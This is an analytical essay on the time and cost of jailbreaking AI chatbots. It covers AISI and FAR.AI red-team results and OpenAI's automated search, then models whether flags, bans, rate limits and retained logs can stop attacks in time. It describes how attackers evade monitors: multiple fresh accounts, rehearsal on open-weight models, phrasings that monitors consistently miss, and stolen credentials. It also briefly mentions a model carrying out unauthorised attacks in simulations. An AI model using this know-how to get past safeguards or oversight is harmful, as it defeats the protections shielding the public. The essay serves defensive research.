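Suppose 100 people attack a chatbot. At the first turn, 20 get a harmful answer and 30 give up. The other 50 send a second message, and 10 of them succeed. The hazard, which is the success rate among people still trying, is 20% at both turns. If nobody had given up, 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, would still have no harmful answer after two turns. About 36 people would have succeeded, compared with the 30 who did. This assumes that those who gave up would have done as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they had received the firmest refusals.

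The same arithmetic applies to Franco's search steps. For TAP on Fable 5, the hazard was about 3.2% at the first step and averaged about 1.5% over the next two. For Fable 5.1, it fell from about 4.7% to about 2.1%.

The hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become more cautious as an attack goes on. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, it falls from 25.5% on the first attempt to 1.1% on the tenth because the easy requests have succeeded and dropped out, not because any request has become harder. To find out whether the length of a conversation itself matters, a tester would have to compare requests of similar difficulty. The answer would help in designing filters that read whole conversations.

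### From queries to seconds

Wang and Wang (2026) reported in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* that one automated attack took about 3 minutes and 10 seconds. This included three calls to a helper model on the researchers' own hardware, which took about 50 seconds each, and three calls to commercial services, which took about 10 seconds each.

One of the three commercial calls scored the result, so the target handled the other two, which took about 20 of the 190 seconds. The first of these was an ordinary question, and only the second contained the attack.

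The researchers used an unusual definition of success, in which the model's reasoning had to contain harmful content while its final answer stayed the same. They accepted any score above the lowest on a five-point scale. They tried each question three times and reported the best result, so a full set of tries would have taken nine or ten minutes. Their success rate isn't comparable with the others, but the split of time between helper and target may be typical of attacks that prepare their messages on a local model.

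Kulshreshtha and colleagues report averages of 8 to 35 calls, which would take about one to six minutes if the calls ran one after another at 10 seconds each. Parallel attacks can be faster. Tan and colleagues ran six searches at once, so a budget of 10 queries could fit into two rounds of calls, or about 20 seconds of the target's time. An attacker with a copy of the target's weights can do the whole search without contacting the service. The attack by Xiu and colleagues took 3.7 hours for 100 requests on one small Llama model, or a little over two minutes each.

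An attack like Wang and Wang's would appear in the defender's logs as a harmless question, a pause of up to a few minutes, and one more message. A limit on messages per minute would hardly slow it down.

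## How long does it take to find a jailbreak that works on most requests?

A universal jailbreak must also work on requests that its author never tried. Testers measure the effort needed to find one mostly in hours of expert work and sometimes in dollars.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The search took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about forty times as long.

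### Why two systems don't make a trend

AISI timed how long experts took to find a single attack that made the model comply with a high share of harmful requests. The two attacks worked about equally well once found, so the gap is in how long they took to find. AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. In its testing generally, though, the information extracted with universal jailbreaks has been about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

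Search time depends on the easiest method available to the attacker on the day of the test. The ten-minute search might have taken hours if the developer had fixed the one publicly known weakness behind it and changed nothing else. A newly published method could also cut a seven-hour search to minutes.

AISI doesn't name either system. If they come from different companies, the gap may reflect how much each company spent on safeguards rather than what the industry learned in six months.

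Each figure also seems to come from a single search, and the length of a search depends partly on luck. Suppose an expert's chance of success in any given minute stays the same throughout a search. If the two systems were equally hard to jailbreak, the second search would take at least forty times as long as the first in only about one pair of searches in forty, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But if the second system were ten times as hard, the second search would take at least forty times as long in one pair in five.

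AISI thinks some developers have made real progress, especially in preventing biological misuse. It credits better safety training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. But it has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

### Differences between companies, subjects and types of access

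AISI also compared search times while changing one factor at a time. Experts needed very different amounts of time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two recent models from different providers. Some systems could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company invests and which of its systems get the strongest safeguards.

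The subject of the request can matter as much as the provider. On the same model, experts took much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, which fits the five hours and ten minutes that Davies reported in his talk. Developers often build a monitor for one subject that doesn't cover others. They can also block a subject more strictly if few people have a harmless reason to ask about it. Coverage can be uneven even within a subject, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

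Models with published weights took very little time to jailbreak, about the same as the less well defended commercial services. An attacker who runs a copy can switch off any separate monitor and easily remove the trained refusals, so they may hardly need a jailbreak.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097).

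AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort put into them. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it because it doesn't measure effort. It also uses attack success rates, not search times. A capable model may even be easier to attack if the attacker can communicate with it in a form that a weaker monitoring model can't decode.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5's safeguards as its "strongest set" to date in the model's system card. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against cyber misuse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses tools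 and works through a task in many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final fix.

Six hours is slightly less than the seven AISI needed for biological misuse on the earlier system, but this doesn't show that safeguards got worse. Cyber misuse is harder to block because so many harmless users ask about cybersecurity. OpenAI lets people use its models to debug code and look for vulnerabilities, so it can't block the whole subject. The two figures may also measure different things. Digital Watch refers to red-teamers in the plural, so six hours may be elapsed time rather than total expert time. If three people worked together for six hours, they spent eighteen expert hours.

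OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the model's launch in July 2026. There is no single time for these searches, but the testers "often" developed the jailbreaks within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

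OpenAI improved the system in response to AISI's findings, and each time AISI found a new jailbreak. This repeated success is more informative than a single success. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The testers had help that an outside attacker wouldn't get. They could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforced and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Such feedback can make the search much shorter. Suppose an attack has to pass three separate checks, and one idea in ten gets past each. Someone who learns only that the whole attempt failed will need about 1,000 attempts on average (10 × 10 × 10), while someone who sees the result of each check can solve them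 one at a time, in about 30 (10 + 10 + 10). Real safeguards are harder to solve separately, but an outsider could well need much longer than AISI did.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June, with similar access. They already knew OpenAI's safeguards well from working with it on earlier launches. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. Its account of their work doesn't include how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each one took, so we can't tell how much of that time it took to find one.

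### Why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks

OpenAI expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each turn would worsen the model's performance and raise the attacker's costs exponentially.

This is true if a single failure ruins the whole attempt. The chance of getting through n turns in a row, with a chance p of success at each, is:

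chance of completing the task = pⁿ

If each turn has a 90% chance of success and any failure means starting over, an attacker would complete a 50-turn task only about 0.5% of the time and would need nearly 200 attempts on average. But if the attacker can retry just the turn that failed, 50 turns take only about 56 tries on average, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the task. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the safeguards doing more than refusing one message, for example by ending the session or restricting the account. A universal jailbreak that works at nearly every turn avoids most of these failures, whether the attacker has to start over or can retry.

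### What 700,000 GPU hours found

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI counts a GPU hour as the work one Nvidia A100 chip does in an hour, so a single A100 would have needed about 80 years to run the search.

OpenAI tested jailbreaks from the search on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could solve by getting past all the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without any jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% with the best jailbreak. After OpenAI added further mitigations, it solved none with the same jailbreak.

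The first two numbers show that this jailbreak hardly damaged the model's abilities. Other jailbreaks may do more damage, which defenders have sometimes hoped for because a confused model is less useful to a criminal. The fall from 83% to 10% shows how much the blocking contributed. The final 0% means only that OpenAI had closed one attack after studying it, and doesn't indicate how long it would take to find another.

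AISI's jailbreaks took a few hours of expert work and the automated one took 80 years of computing, but the results can't be compared directly. AISI's jailbreaks did complete long agentic tasks, but OpenAI doesn't give their success rate on CyberGym. AISI's testers also had detailed feedback from each safeguard, while OpenAI describes the automated methods only in general terms and doesn't say what information was available to them.

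Comparable search times for newer models are hard to find. As of late November 2026, none of the posts listed on AISI's blog was about how long it takes to jailbreak a later model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The September post on GPT-6 Astra covers attacks the model carried out without authorisation in simulations, rather than users getting past its safeguards. The developers may have reported search times in the models' system cards.

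### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures the search for a jailbreak in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, public code and online communities. They tested each model against 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, a tiny sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations.

Attacks were tested in three stages because trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive. Each attack was first tried on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least four of the eight in a domain, it was tried on 24 new requests in that domain. If it succeeded on half of those, it was tried on the domain's full set of 72, where the three-quarters threshold applied.

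| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

The cost is in API credits, the fees a developer charges for calls to its model, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

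cost per universal jailbreak = average cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal, so an attacker would try about 16 to find one. Finding one cost $58, or about $3.65 per attack tested. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would try about 56 attacks, at about $5 each. These figures are approximate because FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for redundant attacks.

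Jailbreaking Gemini therefore costs nearly five times as much as jailbreaking Grok mostly because Gemini resists attacks better, but partly because each attack costs more to test on it. If a developer doubled its prices and changed nothing else, its model would look twice as secure when measured in dollars. The share of attacks that succeed is a better measure of the safeguards, while the dollar figure is more relevant to someone with a limited budget.

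The formula doesn't work for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it would divide by zero. FAR.AI instead estimates the lowest cost that is statistically consistent with finding no universal jailbreaks. A standard method is to calculate how common they could be without any turning up. If 0.3% of random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Universal jailbreaks are therefore probably no more common than that, and an attacker would need at least about 330 attempts on average to find one. Multiplying by the cost of each attempt gives the minimum cost.

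This kind of minimum depends on how long the researchers searched as well as on how strong the model is. If they had tried 10,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times as high. So the $14,200 is only a minimum, not an estimate of what a jailbreak for these models costs. Finding one with this method could cost $15,000 or $15 million, or no combination in the toolkit might work at all.

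### How far to trust the dollar figures

The $58 price for Grok 4.5 is for developing a jailbreak that reaches the three-quarters threshold in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes it as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, which makes the model sound even weaker than the test showed. In biology, the expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

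The cost for cyber misuse alone was $24. This can be lower than the overall figure because the overall figure includes the cost of searching in all five domains but counts a jailbreak that works in several of them only once.

FAR.AI's strict grading probably raises the estimated price. Its graders missed 23.6% of jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that succeeded every time would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed 33%, so even a perfect attack would score 67% and fail. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since the researchers did find universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, their failure to find any for biology on Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that none exist.

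The dollar figures also leave out labour. The expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 1.8% to 46%, so an attacker with that experience would probably spend less on API credits but more on wages. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly did better on the models and domains where random attacks already worked. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two approaches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The expert made existing weaknesses easier to exploit but doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness.

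These findings describe the models as they were in summer 2026. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication, so they may have fixed some of the weaknesses since.

### Why experts broke GPT-5.6 when FAR.AI didn't

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, while FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, in any domain. AISI had also jailbroken GPT-5.5, in six hours, while all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on it failed.

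Timm and colleagues wrote each attack in advance and never changed it in response to the model's replies, though some attacks included a prepared follow-up message. They excluded methods that adjust an attack based on the results, because running them on so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. One of the methods FAR.AI left out was an automated one that AISI had announced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says explicitly that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

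AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and on GPT-5.6 they could also see how each safeguard responded. FAR.AI used the same API as paying customers.

AISI also tested earlier, before launch, while OpenAI was still making changes. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after the 9 July launch. By then OpenAI had worked to close the jailbreaks that AISI and the private testers had reported, so some of FAR.AI's attacks might have worked a month earlier. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks even after those fixes.

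The tasks may also have affected the results, since a safeguard could be strong on one kind of task and weak on another. FAR.AI asked for written answers and didn't let the models use tools, whereas AISI also tested long agentic tasks.

These findings don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had protected GPT-5.6 Sol against a large sample of known techniques, but not against skilled people who could develop new ones with inside information. That protection is still worth having because it stops people who rely on techniques they find on forums, who far outnumber experts like those AISI employs.

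### What each search can rule out

A successful search sets an upper limit on how long a jailbreak takes to find, but only for a similar attacker. AISI's experts needed at most about six hours for GPT-5.5, and often succeeded within hours for GPT-5.6. An expert without the same access might need much longer, and a novice might never succeed. The upper limits of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages. An attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would first have to build something similar, although FAR.AI says that some of the ingredients take only about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine.

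Because the search failed, $14,200 is only a lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most requests by random search with FAR.AI's toolkit. A cleverer attacker might spend far less to find one for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. The figure also doesn't cover jailbreaks that work on only a few requests.

OpenAI's automated search was probably much larger than FAR.AI's. Assuming a GPU hour costs one dollar, the search would have cost $700,000, about fifty times FAR.AI's minimum. Its best result still solved only a tenth of the CyberGym tasks before the final fixes. This is some evidence that purely automated attacks on GPT-5.6 are expensive, though it comes from the company that sells the model.

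None of these results shows how long a real criminal would typically take to find such a jailbreak. The people in the tests were either unusually skilled and well informed, or deliberately limited to fixed attacks. Most real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two groups, but the tests don't show where.

### Searching once and using the result many times

The time it takes to find a jailbreak protects a model only until someone shares what they found. The weakness behind AISI's ten-minute search may have taken days to discover, but anyone who learned of it afterwards didn't need to repeat that work.

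The time spent on each harmful answer is:

time per answer = search time ÷ number of answers + execution time

Suppose someone spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, and each answer then takes a minute to get. If that person wants 40 answers, each takes an average of eleven and a half minutes, including ten and a half for the search. If 100 people share the jailbreak and want 40 answers each, the search adds only about six seconds per answer. Those who didn't do the search can start getting answers within minutes and may need no particular skill.

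Developers patch exact attacks that circulate widely, which is why Timm and colleagues adapted public methods instead of copying them. Copied wording may soon stop working, but people who know how to rework the idea behind it can still use it. Keeping a jailbreak secret makes it last longer but limits how many people can use it. Reusing a jailbreak doesn't speed up the task itself. If a cyberattack takes hundreds of tool calls, the attacker still has to wait for them, and the jailbreak has to keep working throughout.

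AISI and FAR.AI report the jailbreaks they find to the developers and don't publish the details, so their searches shouldn't make later attacks easier. Criminals have no reason to do the same, and nobody knows how many working jailbreaks they have.

Reusing a jailbreak can also leave the defender with no failed attempts to notice. A person searching for a jailbreak on the live service may send hundreds of messages that the safeguards block, which gives the defender hours to notice, but a person who has been given a finished one may get a harmful answer with the first message.

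## Can a warning, a ban or a human reviewer arrive in time?

Warnings, bans and human reviews all take time, so they can stop an attack only if it lasts long enough. Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*, turned this into a rule for computer networks. A network is secure if its protection holds for longer than the defender needs to detect an attack and respond to it:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection lasts, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to respond. The security writer Winn Schwartau was arguing against "fortress mentality", the belief that a high enough wall will keep attackers out. Schwartau (2000) said in Times Higher Education that he and a companion had worked out the approach in Warsaw.

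### Nine minutes and ten seconds

In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery shop. The window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second (D), and the robbers expect the police two minutes later (R). The owner needs to know how much they can take in those 121 seconds, which Schwartau calls the exposure time. Nobody could tell him how long a firewall would withstand an attack, so he advised network owners to assume that P is zero and to measure D + R.

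In Schwartau's network example, software detects the intrusion in 10 seconds. Notifying somebody takes two minutes, getting that person to a computer takes five, and fixing the problem takes two, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. These are round numbers for teaching, and he admits the five minutes is generous. He also says notification can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they review accounts but not how long a review takes, so this section uses Schwartau's total as a stand-in.

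The average attack in Pillar's field study took 42 seconds, so someone could carry out 13 such attacks before that response was complete. Even a reviewer already at the right screen would need 4 minutes and 10 seconds, about six times as long as the average attack. Only unusually long attacks in the study, such as the 14-minute maximum, would still be under way.

P is much longer when an attacker has to search for a jailbreak on the live service. The UK AI Security Institute's seven-hour search lasted about 46 times as long as Schwartau's response, so a reviewer would have had plenty of time to respond if something had flagged the search early. A review desk that is far too slow to stop an attacker who arrives with a finished jailbreak can therefore be fast enough to stop one who still has to find it.

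### From a flag to a ban

Account-level monitoring starts with signals from individual messages. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of violation. OpenAI also uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. These could be repeated attempts to chain exploits together, or repeated requests for practical help with biology that OpenAI's policy forbids. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra, it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations.

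OpenAI then combines various signals to assess an account's potential for misuse. Accounts that reach a set threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. Context matters because the same question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from the person responsible for fixing it.

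A ban is the most severe of several possible responses. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict access to the most sensitive capabilities, or ask the user to apply to a programme for vetted users. Anthropic can issue warnings. A warning may put off someone who is just curious, but the account keeps working, and a determined attacker learns that something attracted attention.

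When thousands of people use a model through another company's app, banning the app would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore lets its business customers attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because some of the people it flags are doing valuable defensive work.

### A race between the flag and the harmful answer

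Many attacks are a series of attempts, any of which may succeed or be flagged. In the simplest model, the defender flags each attempt with probability q. If the defender flags an attempt, it blocks the attempt and immediately closes the account. An unflagged attempt succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the attacker tries again.

Each attempt therefore has three possible outcomes. It ends in a ban with probability q, in a harmful answer with probability p(1 − q), and otherwise in another attempt. Further attempts only repeat the same choice, so the attacker's overall chance is the share of endings that are harmful answers:

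chance of success before closure = p(1 − q) ÷ [q + p(1 − q)]

If p is 20% and q is 50%, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer without a ban and a 50% chance of ending in a ban. The attacker therefore has about a 17% chance of getting a harmful answer before being banned. Pillar also found a 20% success rate per attempt, though it is unclear what counted as an attempt.

The defender's speed matters a great deal in this model. In the table, p is always 20%, and q is 50% except where a row changes it. Where timing matters, the attacker tries about once every eight seconds, the average pace of Pillar's interactions.

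| What the defender does | Attacker's chance of success on one account |
|---|---|
| Blocks flagged attempts and closes the account at the first flag | 17% |
| Blocks nothing and closes the account after five attempts | 67% |
| Blocks flagged attempts and closes the account at the fifth flag | 60% |
| Blocks flagged attempts and closes the account 9 minutes 10 seconds after the first flag | over 99% |
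| Does the same, but allows only one attempt every two minutes after the first flag | 45% |
| Blocks flagged attempts, raises q to 90% after the first flag, and closes the account at the second | 18% |

Blocking alone halves the attacker's chance on each attempt, from 20% to 10%. A patient attacker can make up for that by trying more often, and nine minutes is enough for about 65 more attempts. Throttling cuts that number to four, which gives the reviewer more time to act, although it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed.

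A ban at the first flag would also hit many innocent people. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages a month to a service with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in that month (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the service waits for five flags, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to about 0.4%, but the attacker's chance of success rises from 17% to 60%. In practice, false flags are also likely to be concentrated among people such as security researchers, who would reach five much sooner.

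The approach in the last row of the table avoids much of this conflict. The first flag only makes the blocking stricter, so a harmless user loses some answers but keeps the account, and an attacker does hardly better than under an immediate ban. OpenAI's option of moving an account to a more restrictive configuration could work this way, though the benefit depends on how much stricter that configuration is.

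OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of q for a well-defended model. On difficult examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. If every flag closed the account, and p were still 20%, an attacker would succeed about 1.1% of the time in biology and 4.6% in cyber. But OpenAI's flags don't automatically close accounts, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of messages designed to avoid it. GPT-5.6 is also trained to refuse, though, so p may be well below 20%.

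### Why a slow search is easier to catch

Even a weak detector can flag a long search for a jailbreak. If an attacker makes one attempt a minute and each has a 1% chance of being flagged, the first flag arrives after 100 minutes on average. The chance of escaping detection is about 90% for a ten-minute search (0.99¹⁰) and about 1.5% for a seven-hour search (0.99⁴²⁰).

After a flag, the response has to arrive before the attacker's search ends. If review takes six hours, only a flag in the first hour leaves enough time, and the chance of a flag that early is about 45%. Slow review therefore loses most of the advantage that a long search gives the defender.

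A rate limit, which caps how many messages an account can send in a given period, slows the search for a jailbreak. If an account could make only ten attempts an hour, 420 attempts would take 42 hours instead of seven. The expected number of flags would be the same, but the reviewer would have six times as long to act on them. The limit would do little to stop someone who already has a working jailbreak that needs five messages.

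These results are sensitive to the flag rate. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, a seven-hour search would go undetected about 66% of the time.

### Fresh accounts

Attackers can also open more accounts. In the race where one account has a 17% chance of success, ten fresh accounts raise the chance of at least one success to 84% (1 − (5/6)¹⁰). At the 4.6% calculated for cyber, ten accounts raise it to about 38%.

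Spreading a search over several accounts also weakens detection. If the seven-hour search runs on 42 accounts with ten attempts each, about four of them will be flagged. With each ban, the attacker loses one account and a few minutes' work, while the other 38 or so accounts raise no suspicion. If the defender can link the accounts, one flag can expose them all, and the chance that the whole search goes unnoticed is back to 1.5%.

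Developers try to link accounts that belong to the same user. *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of OpenAI's statement, reports that OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. It is unclear how often this works.

Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. An attacker who wins one race in six needs six accounts per success on average, so a check that adds $100 to the cost of an account adds $600 to the cost of a success. If the check limits each person to one account, the attacker's chance of success stays at 17%. Anthropic was introducing identity verification for "a few use cases" in spring 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity to apply for its more permissive cyber access, and those who get it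 must turn on extra account security to keep using its most cyber-capable models.

That security requirement matters because an attacker may take over an account that has already passed the checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen business credentials. Such an account has a real owner and a history of legitimate use, so a change in how it is used may be the only sign of the theft.

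### Rehearsals and repeated misses

If an attacker runs the seven-hour search on a model with published weights, the defender sees only the final attack, which lasts a minute or less. However, the open model lacks the target's monitors, so an attack that worked in rehearsal may still fail or be flagged on the real service.

The simple model of the race also gives every attempt the same independent chance of being flagged, which is unlikely because a monitor that misses one way of wording a request will probably miss it again. In an extreme case, half of all attackers use a style the monitor never flags, and it always catches the other half. The average chance of a flag, q, is still 50%, but half of the attackers eventually succeed on their first account, instead of 17%. Extra accounts don't help the other half, who fail every time, so the success rate with ten accounts is still 50%, compared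 with 84% in the simple model.

Slow searches are affected in the same way. If half of attackers have a 2% chance of being flagged on each attempt and the rest have no chance, the average is still 1%, but about half of all seven-hour searches go undetected. More monitoring time doesn't help if the monitor can't recognise the attack. A second detector helps most if it relies on different signals, such as a sudden change in how an account is used, because it may catch attackers whose wording gets past the first.

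### Thirty days of stored conversations

A system that deletes each conversation immediately can't compare it with later ones. Some of Anthropic's business customers had their conversations deleted this way, under a policy called zero data retention. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic ended this policy for the model and required 30 days of storage. Consumer accounts were unaffected, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

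Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that would not be visible in any single message. A harmless-looking request may be one of hundreds of slight variations, or a small part of an espionage or extortion campaign. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company tries to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to limit other jailbreaks to narrow uses. It then relies on monitoring to "quickly detect and shut down" successful attacks, but the statement doesn't define "quickly".

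Storing conversations lets the defender investigate past attacks, although it doesn't by itself speed up the response. If Anthropic learns of a jailbreak two weeks after someone first used it, it should still be able to check earlier conversations to see who else tried it and what they got. A very patient attacker could take advantage of the 30-day limit. At one attempt a day, 420 attempts would take 14 months, and only about 30 would be in storage at any time. But Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, so flags from older attempts could still accumulate.

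By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. These controls protect customers, but any approval step would slow the response.

Anthropic kept the rule for later models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (designated in November 2026), and to the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows exceptions only with the company's express authorisation.

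Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found data retention difficult to accept. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a customer keep the stored data in its own cloud account. Automated systems still look for serious misuse across a rolling window of traffic, but they send their flags to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. While the new system is being introduced, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to these customers.

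Because flags go to the customer, the response time depends partly on the customer's security team. A large bank may have someone on duty all night, and its staff are well placed to recognise a stolen login or a misbehaving employee. A smaller firm might not read a weekend flag until Monday. The arrangement offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, so its safety depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

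OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. Earlier safeguards for customers with zero data retention could judge only one interaction at a time. When the new system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can decide whether to act, while the customer gets the full alert.

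This lets OpenAI restrict an account without waiting for the customer. But its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the flag was a mistake unless the customer shares it, so OpenAI may have to act on weaker evidence or wait for an explanation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies in August, when OpenAI was still testing its system with early customers. Anthropic's policy has since moved closer to OpenAI's, and both companies now plan to let automated systems look for patterns in data that customers control.

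### What the ban figures show

Developers publish more about how many accounts they ban than about how quickly they ban them. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, an average of about 44 a minute. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each account would have needed a full-time staff of roughly a thousand for those six months, so software probably made most of the decisions.

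The total was nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous half-year. The earlier totals were 690,000 for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.1 million for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The jump in 2026 could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection. Most of the banned users may never have tried a jailbreak, because the bans cover every kind of policy violation, including use from an unsupported country.

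Appeals are a weak measure of how many bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. Those reversals were roughly 0.1% of all bans, but the share of wrongful bans could be much higher because fewer than one in 25 banned accounts appealed. Some people with a good case may have opened another account instead.

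None of these figures includes the time from the first suspicious message to the ban. A company could ban millions of accounts within seconds or after several weeks and report the same total. The median delay and the number of harmful answers each account received before its ban would be much better measures of whether enforcement arrives in time.

### When a late response still helps

A ban comes too late to stop an attacker who, like Ana in the museum example, needs only one answer. A longer project gives the defender more chances to stop it. An attacker with a universal jailbreak who needs forty answers and can get one every 30 seconds could finish in 20 minutes. A response after 9 minutes and 10 seconds would stop that attacker at 18 answers, but a six-hour review would end too late. If the attacker had to spend a day in a laboratory after each answer to learn what to ask next, a six-hour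 review would stop the project after the first answer.

OpenAI's approach to biological misuse depends on an attack being this second kind of project. Its hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated troubleshooting at several stages, so frequent refusals or bans would cause "meaningful friction". OpenAI therefore worries less about one response getting past one layer of defence. The hypothesis is more convincing for novices, who are likely to get stuck many times, than for experts, who may lack only one piece of information.

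Cyberattacks also take many steps, but the steps can happen much faster. At ten seconds each, 200 turns take about 33 minutes, and Schwartau's response would arrive around turn 55. A 50-turn task would be over before then. As models get faster, a person will have less time to intervene in the same number of turns, although an automatic restriction could still take effect after the first few.

An attacker banned partway through keeps whatever the model has already provided. If the remaining answers are easy to find elsewhere, or the attacker has another account ready, the ban may cause a delay of only a few minutes. It sets the attacker back much further if they still need the model to interpret failed experiments or adapt an exploit to a particular network, because those questions arise only after earlier steps have gone wrong.

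## What can an input filter stop before the model answers?

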